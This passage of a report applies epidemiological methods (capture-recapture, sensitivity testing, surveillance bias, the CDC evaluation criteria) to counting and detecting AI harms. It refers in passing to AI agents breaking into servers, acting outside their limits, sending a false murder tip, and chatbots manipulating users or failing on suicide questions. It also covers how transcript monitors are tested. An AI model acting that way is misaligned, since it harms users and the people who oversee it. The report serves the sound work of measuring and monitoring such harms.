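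Kolomiiets gives a real example, estimating the number of mistakes made by software that merges duplicate records. In one check of 60 merges, 59 could be judged right or wrong, and one of those was wrong. At that rate, the 3,441 merges that the software makes automatically would include about 58 mistakes, with a range from 1 to 313. Kolomiiets had by then added rules to prevent this kind of mistake, so the estimate describes an earlier version of the software.

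Multiplying the reviewers' findings to estimate a total also multiplies their errors. If the reviewers also wrongly flag one in every 1,000 harmless conversations, the expected estimate rises from 2,000 to 3,000. If they instead miss half of the real cases, the true total is closer to 4,000. Mistaken answers were also a problem for NASA's telephone survey of pilots, because a few of them could outnumber the true reports of a rare event.

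Ge and colleagues show how to combine a random sample with a longer but biased list. They wanted to know how many breast cancer patients in Atlanta had had a recurrence. Existing reports flagged some patients but were incomplete and sometimes wrong, so they drew 200 patients at random from the cancer registry, and trained staff checked those patients' medical records.

A chatbot company could do the same. Suppose its software has flagged 2,000 of the million conversations as harmful, and reviewers then read 10,000 conversations (1 per cent) chosen at random. The sample happens to include 20 flagged conversations, of which 14 turn out to be harmful, so the positive predictive value of the flags is 70 per cent. The reviewers also find 6 harmful conversations that the software did not flag. The estimate adds the flags that are probably real to the missed harms, scaled up:

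0.7 × 2,000 + 6 / 0.01 = 1,400 + 600 = 2,000.

The random sample alone would give the same total, since it contains 20 harmful conversations, but its margin of error would be about 870, compared with about 620 for the combined estimate. If staff also checked all 2,000 flagged conversations, the margin would fall to about 480, and this would be far less work than reading another 10,000.

A random sample solves the problem of dependent lists. Complaints, software flags and news reports can influence one another, but the analyst can merge them into one list and compare it with the sample. The sample is independent because reviewers draw it without regard to who is already on the list. They need a complete register to draw it from, however. A company has one for its own conversations, but no register exists of everyone whom an AI system has affected.

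### Multiplying up from a known share

If a method is known to find a certain share of cases, dividing its count by that share gives the total. Suppose a company audits its chatbot and finds 100 harmful conversations, of which users had complained about 5. The complaint form has a sensitivity of 5 per cent. The next year the company receives 60 valid complaints, which implies

60 / 0.05 = 1,200

harmful conversations. Because the sensitivity comes from only 5 complaints, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11 per cent, and the total could be anywhere from about 530 to 3,700.

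The American estimate of unreported car crashes uses this method, and it is fairly trustworthy because researchers measured the share for American crashes. Nobody has measured the share for most AI harms. The table shows how many events 100 reports of an AI harm would imply if the share were the same as in aviation, medicine or road safety.

| Borrowed from | Share of events found | Implied total |
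|---|---|---|
| Police records of American injury crashes | 68% | 147 |
| One airline's pilots, precursors of mid-air collisions | 53.8% | 186 |
| American hospital staff, harms to Medicare patients in 2008 | 14% | 714 |
| Voluntary reports of drug side effects | 6% | 1,667 |
| The same airline's pilots, precursors of runway excursions | 4.3% | 2,326 |

The highest total is about 16 times the lowest, and there is no good reason to think any of these figures applies to chatbots. Two of the figures come from the same pilots using the same reporting system.

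A multiplier can also go out of date within a single field. Based on estimates by Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database gained one individual case for every 1.2 million failed chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm in 2024, and one for every 670,000 in 2025. Multiplying the six cases from 2025 by the 2024 figure would have given an estimate of 7.2 million failures instead of 4 million.

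### What finding nothing means

A random sample with no cases of a harm still sets an upper limit on how common the harm is. If a share p of all records contain the harm, the chance that n randomly chosen records contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so analysts use 3/n as a 95 per cent upper limit. If reviewers read 1,000 random conversations and find no cases, the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, but a million conversations could still include up to 3,000 harmful ones.

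If the reviewers would notice only some of the harms, the limit is higher:

3 / (n × sensitivity).

With a sensitivity of 50 per cent, the limit doubles to 6 in 1,000, or 6,000 harmful conversations in a million.

The result applies only to the kind of record in the sample. In an early check, Kolomiiets examined 40 proposed merges and found no mistakes, which suggested an error rate below 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. But in all 40 cases the two records named the same operator, so the sample included none of the more doubtful matches. Kolomiiets then checked 30 merges from a riskier group, accidents with few deaths involving mass-produced aircraft of large operators, and found 4 mistakes. A later random sample of 60 merges from the finished software contained no mistakes, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 5 per cent, or some 170 of the 3,441 automatic merges. Lowering that limit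 below 1 per cent would take about 300 checks without a mistake.

The same reasoning applies when a company searches all its records. Anthropic's scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found the four break-ins the company already knew about and no others as serious. The number of cases such a search could have missed is at most about 3 divided by its sensitivity, the share of cases it detects. If the scan detects half of such incidents, as many as 6 more could remain, or 30 if it detects a tenth. The calculation gives no upper limit for a type of incident that the scan cannot recognise.

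A company cannot use a lack of complaints to set an upper limit on harm, because both n and the sensitivity are unknown. It does not know how many users were harmed, how many of those noticed, or how many knew where to complain.

### The data an AI estimate would need

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the total number of AI incidents based on the overlap between databases. The OECD says that its monitor probably covers only a subset of incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a paper on a catalogue of failures by AI agents, states that none of its counts estimates how common the failures are. One independent research site supplies more of the catalogue's sources than any other, so the catalogue partly reflects what that site chose to publish.

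The closest published figures, from Mengesha and colleagues, cover only failed responses about suicide and self-harm in one country. Estimating one harm at a time is sensible, because a total that added deaths to misleading answers would be hard to interpret even if accurate.

Capture-recapture would benefit most from a list of cases that did not come from the news. The EU's reporting rules for high-risk systems could supply one after December 2027. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports will go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. A regulator could still match the reports privately against the public databases and publish how many cases appear only in the reports, only in the news, and in both. Companies may be more likely to report an incident that is already in the newspapers, so the estimate would probably be too low.

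The databases would also need to record when and where each harm happened and which system was involved, and to keep the original source of every entry. The OECD has described plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. These could serve as separate lists if the OECD labels them clearly, but merging them into one total will repeat the problem that Kolomiiets ran into. Researchers also need to be able to download the data, and Mengesha and colleagues found that the OECD's website allowed only 100 results at a time.

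For harms that appear in logs, a company would need to publish the number of conversations, the size of the random sample, the number of harms its reviewers found in that sample, and how many harms the same reviewers caught in a test with known answers. It would not have to release the conversations themselves.

Harms that happen after a conversation ends need a different register, such as death records, which list nearly everyone who died, whether or not anyone suspected a chatbot. If coroners examined the phones of a random 500 people who had died by suicide and found recent conversations with a chatbot about suicide in 10 cases, the estimate would be 2 per cent of all suicides, with a range of about 1 to 3.7 per cent. This would be the share of suicides that followed such conversations, and estimating how many of them the chatbot caused would require a comparison group.

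## Judging whether a detection system works

A detection method's sensitivity is hard to measure when nobody knows the true number of cases. Public health agencies have had this problem for much longer than AI companies. The agencies can't know how many people caught an infection, since many never see a doctor, but they still have to decide which reporting systems are worth funding.

The usual guide dates from 2001, when German, Lee and colleagues, in *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, set out criteria for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A supplement from CDC deals with spotting outbreaks early, and CDC (2024) has updated the general evaluation framework behind the guidelines, but neither appears to replace them. These are the criteria that matter most for AI harms:

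| Criterion | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of real cases that the system finds | Compare with medical records or a register, or estimate the total from overlapping lists |
| Positive predictive value | Share of recorded cases that are real | Investigate recorded cases and count those that hold up |
| Completeness | How much of each record staff have filled in | Count the blank and "unknown" answers |
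| Representativeness | Whether recorded cases resemble all cases in time, place and type of person | Compare with a sample drawn in a different way |
| Timeliness | Delay between steps, such as illness and report | Subtract the dates |
| Cost and burden | Money, staff time and people's willingness to take part | Add up hours and expenses, and count refusals |

Completeness here concerns the details within each record, although people often use the word for the share of cases found.

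Better detection usually costs more. In Kentucky in 1983, health staff phoned doctors to ask about cases of hepatitis A instead of waiting for reports. The calls and staff time cost about $4,300. The staff found nine additional cases, and treating those patients' contacts prevented an estimated seven more. That was probably worth the cost, but the same effort would have been wasted on a harmless disease.

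### Lyme disease in Massachusetts

Counting cases of Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, is a good example of the trade-offs. Laboratories in Massachusetts used to send positive tests to the state health department, which then mailed each patient's doctor a form asking about symptoms. In 2016 the department stopped sending the forms because the work had become too much for its staff and the doctors.

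The national definition of a Lyme disease case still required clinical information, so the national count left out most Massachusetts cases. *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*, by Kugeler, Earley and colleagues, reports an average of 144 cases a year in the state for 2017 to 2019. In 2022 a new definition let states with a lot of Lyme disease report cases on laboratory evidence alone, and Massachusetts reported 5,052. The national total rose from an average of 37,118 to 62,551. Kugeler and colleagues think the change in method, not a greater risk of infection, probably explains the rise.

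The Canadian study *Changing case definition* isolates the effect better because the researchers applied a new definition to old reports. This raised Nova Scotia's count of confirmed cases for 2018 to 2022 from 1,745 to 4,238, though the number of infections was the same.

The new American definition of a Lyme disease case reduced the burden on health departments and made high-incidence states easier to compare. However, the share of cases in which departments knew when the illness began fell from 68 per cent to under 5 per cent. The rate of reported cases among people aged 65 and over roughly doubled, possibly in part because a positive test can reflect an old infection. The definition also misses patients whose doctors recognise the early rash and treat it without a test. The national total rose after the change but is still only about 13 per cent of the estimated 476,000 Lyme diagnoses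 a year.

Nagavedu, Eberhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Health Record Data for Lyme Disease Surveillance, Massachusetts, USA, 2017–2018*, searched medical records for cases. They sorted patients at two practice groups by the signs of Lyme disease in their records, and health department staff read a random selection of charts from each category. For example, 158 patients had a diagnosis code and an antibiotic prescription but no positive test. Staff read 40 of those charts and found 25 cases, which implies about 99 cases among the 158. The estimates for all ten categories added up to about 229 cases, and the researchers measured each sign against that total.

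| Sign in the record | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | 87% | 53% |
| Positive antibody screening test | 57% | 58% |
| Diagnosis code and an antibiotic within 14 days | 67% | 69% |
| The code and antibiotic, or a positive Western blot (a confirmatory test) | 100% | 82% |

Requiring an antibiotic as well as a code removes many false cases but loses some real ones. Accepting a positive Western blot as an alternative adds patients the stricter rule misses, so both measures improve.

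The 100 per cent sensitivity is too high, because staff found a few cases among patients who had only a diagnosis code, and the final rule leaves those patients out. The error comes from pooling charts that staff had sampled at very different rates. Adding up the published categories one by one gives a sensitivity of 92 per cent (about 212 of the 229 cases) and a positive predictive value of 75 per cent. These are still good results, but the 229 includes only patients with at least one sign in their records, so nobody knows how many infected patients had none.

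### Looking harder and appearing worse

*Surveillance bias* is ascertainment bias that arises when some people or organisations look harder for a problem than others do. The best-known hospital example is deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The clot often causes no symptoms, but it can break off, lodge in the lungs and kill the patient. Ultrasound can find the clot before that happens.

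Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rating Hospital Quality Means Asking the Right Questions, Experts Say* (2011) reports that Maryland regulators noticed the Johns Hopkins Hospital had the state's highest rate of these clots. Elliott Haut, a surgeon there, recalled them essentially asking, "why are you doing such a bad job?" The hospital regularly scanned high-risk trauma patients before they had symptoms, while some other hospitals did not. Haut and his colleague Peter Pronovost argued that comparing clot rates is meaningless unless hospitals look for clots in the same way.

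Hospitals that scan more patients for blood clots tend to record more clots. *Screening and Diagnosis of VTE* (Kodadek and Haut, 2016) cites a trauma centre that did four times as many ultrasounds and found ten times as many clots after it introduced routine scanning. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) covers 954,926 surgical discharges of Medicare patients. Per 1,000 discharges, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment to slightly more patients but recorded higher clot rates.

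Doctors also order scans when they suspect a clot, so some hospitals may have scanned more because their patients had more clots. Bilimoria and colleagues adjusted the clot rates for patients' risks, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. The number of clots found per 100 scans also fell from roughly 16 to 8, which suggests that the hospitals that scanned the most were scanning many patients who were less likely to have a clot.

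A high rate isn't proof of good care either. Some of the extra clots found by scanning would never have caused trouble, and the blood thinners that treat them can cause dangerous bleeding. Guidelines from American chest physicians advise against routine scanning of major trauma patients. But Medicare also gave hospitals a financial reason not to look, because it refused to pay for treating clots after certain orthopaedic operations.

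AI companies face a similar incentive. Anthropic made most of the 2026 disclosures about agents acting outside their limits, and it had searched 481 million transcripts. Suppose two companies each have 100 serious incidents in a year. One searches its logs and finds 80, while the other barely looks and finds 5. If both publish everything they find, the first will appear 16 times as dangerous. Even if it halved its true number of incidents and still found 80% of them, it would publish 40 and appear eight times as dangerous.

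Haut and Pronovost suggested judging hospitals partly on what they do, such as the share of patients who get the right preventive treatment. Regulators could similarly judge an AI company on the share of its transcripts that it searches, how quickly it searches them, and how well its detectors perform in tests. They could then penalise the company for failing to look for harms instead of for finding them. The share searched would not be enough by itself, because a company could search every transcript with a useless detector.

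### Five ways of finding AI harms

The table applies the CDC criteria to the main ways of finding AI harms. Where the published figures don't include a value, the entry is "Unknown", followed by a reason to expect a high or low value.

| | News databases | Legal reporting | Log review | Monitoring public posts | Population studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Unknown; low for failures that journalists find dull | Unknown; zero for harms the company never notices | Unknown; Anthropic's first search missed a break-in | Unknown; most users probably post nothing | Depends on size; the biology trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds |
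| Positive predictive value | Unknown; entries can be unproven allegations | Unknown; probably high, since companies investigate first | Tiny at the first pass of Anthropic's large scan; unknown after review | Unknown; people can fake screenshots | Not applicable; studies estimate effects, not cases |
| Completeness | Low; articles often omit the model version | Potentially high, but the public sees little | High for what the system did, low for what followed | Partial; often a single screenshot | High for the outcomes that researchers choose |
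| Representativeness | Poor; favours novel and English-language stories | Poor; the rules in force cover mainly severe events at large developers | Good for the logs searched, but omits open models | Poor; favours technical users of X | Good with a random sample; volunteers may differ from ordinary users |
| Timeliness | Often weeks or months | Up to 15 days after discovery, with no limit before it | 72 days to possibly 13 months in the 2026 cases | Minutes after a post, in principle | Months or years |
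| Burden | Light for companies, heavier for editors | Moderate; takes engineers' and lawyers' time | High; takes computing, reviewers and access to private records | Light; needs no company's help | High; the biology trial cost $1.9 million |

Sharek could give numbers for several entries in a similar table for hospitals because researchers had run different methods on the same patient charts. The closest comparison for news databases is by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who found that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected from X. But their list is incomplete and many of its entries were minor, so the comparison is a poor measure of how many serious harms the database misses.

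Their data also show the trade-off between finding more cases and finding only real ones. Of their 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 out of 9 for strength of evidence, the lowest passing mark. Raising the pass mark to 6 would leave 182 incidents, removing those with weaker evidence but probably also many real ones.

A measure of timeliness has to include both the time from an event to its detection and the time from detection to disclosure. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip and another 9 to tell the police. A law requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have cut the total from 81 days to 73. Continuous monitoring could have removed most of the delay.

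How quickly a system needs to detect a harm depends on how the harm spreads. German and colleagues mention a study of Shigella, a contagious gut infection, in which health officials typically heard of a case 11 days after symptoms began. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think an emergency response to an AI agent may need information within hours or even minutes, which would rule out most of the methods in the table.

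### Planting test events

A company can measure its detector's sensitivity without knowing how many real harms occurred. Testers create records that contain a known harm, hide them among the real ones, and count how many the detector finds. Suppose they plant 50 transcripts in which an agent breaks into a server, and the monitoring team flags 40. The sensitivity for that kind of event is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 66 to 90. The testers can also record how long each detection took. They must remove the planted records afterwards so that these aren't counted as real incidents.

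When testers plant harmful events to see how many a detector finds, the result depends on which harms they think to plant. A detector might find 95 per cent of break-ins but only 20 per cent of conversations in which a chatbot gradually manipulates someone. If four-fifths of the planted events are break-ins and the rest are manipulation, it scores 80 per cent. If nine-tenths of the real harms are manipulation and the rest are break-ins, it finds only 27.5 per cent of them. Testers should therefore report a separate figure for each type of harm, though they cannot produce one for types that nobody has imagined.

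Testers also need to plant events wherever a company keeps records, before anyone decides which records to search. If they had planted events only in the files that Anthropic's first search covered, the detector could have scored 100 per cent even though that search missed the fourth break-in.

An outside regulator could run a version of this test without seeing any customer's data. Its staff could open ordinary accounts, hold staged conversations about suicide or a dangerous drug schedule, and later ask the company which ones its monitors flagged. The test would work only if the company could not recognise the accounts and the staged users behaved like real ones, which is difficult to keep up over months of conversation.

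Researchers can test a population study in a similar way, by checking whether its method detects a well-established harm. The European medical records that showed the danger of rofecoxib passed such a test. A news database is harder to test, because nobody should plant false stories in the press.

### Searching the same records twice

The other direct method is to have a second team search the same records without seeing the first team's results. Suppose the first team finds 40 harmful transcripts, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30, so its estimated sensitivity is 80 per cent. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. Together they found 46 cases, and the capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 50.

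Matching cases is easy here, because each transcript can have its own number, but both teams can still miss the same kinds of harm. If the logs contain another 50 harmful transcripts of a kind that neither team recognises, the first team's true sensitivity is 40 per cent instead of 80. Two teams that use the same language model to read transcripts are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

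For common harms, a better check is to have a second team read everything in a random sample, as doctors did to test the Global Trigger Tool. This doesn't work for break-ins by AI agents, which are too rare to show up reliably in a random sample.

Some AI monitoring has had partial tests of this kind. Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the break-ins it already knew about, much like a test with planted events. Three incidents are too few to measure sensitivity, since a monitor that finds only 37 per cent of such incidents would still catch all three about 1 time in 20. The company had also studied those incidents before the test. The discovery of the fourth break-in amounted to an accidental second search.

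To test the software that scored posts from X, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the scores that two experts and nine language models gave to 52 posts. The experts' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.70, and the best model's agreement with their combined judgement was 0.77. This is good evidence that the model applied the scoring rules about as consistently as a person would. The test did not measure sensitivity, because it covered only the last stage of the search.

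An earlier stage had rejected about 3.2 million of the 3.4 million posts collected. If 1 in 1,000 of the rejected posts contained a credible report, the researchers missed about 3,200 reports, compared with the 895 they kept. They instructed the first-stage model to let doubtful posts through, so the number missed may be much smaller. To show that it was below about 320, someone would have to read roughly 30,000 randomly chosen rejected posts and find no credible reports.
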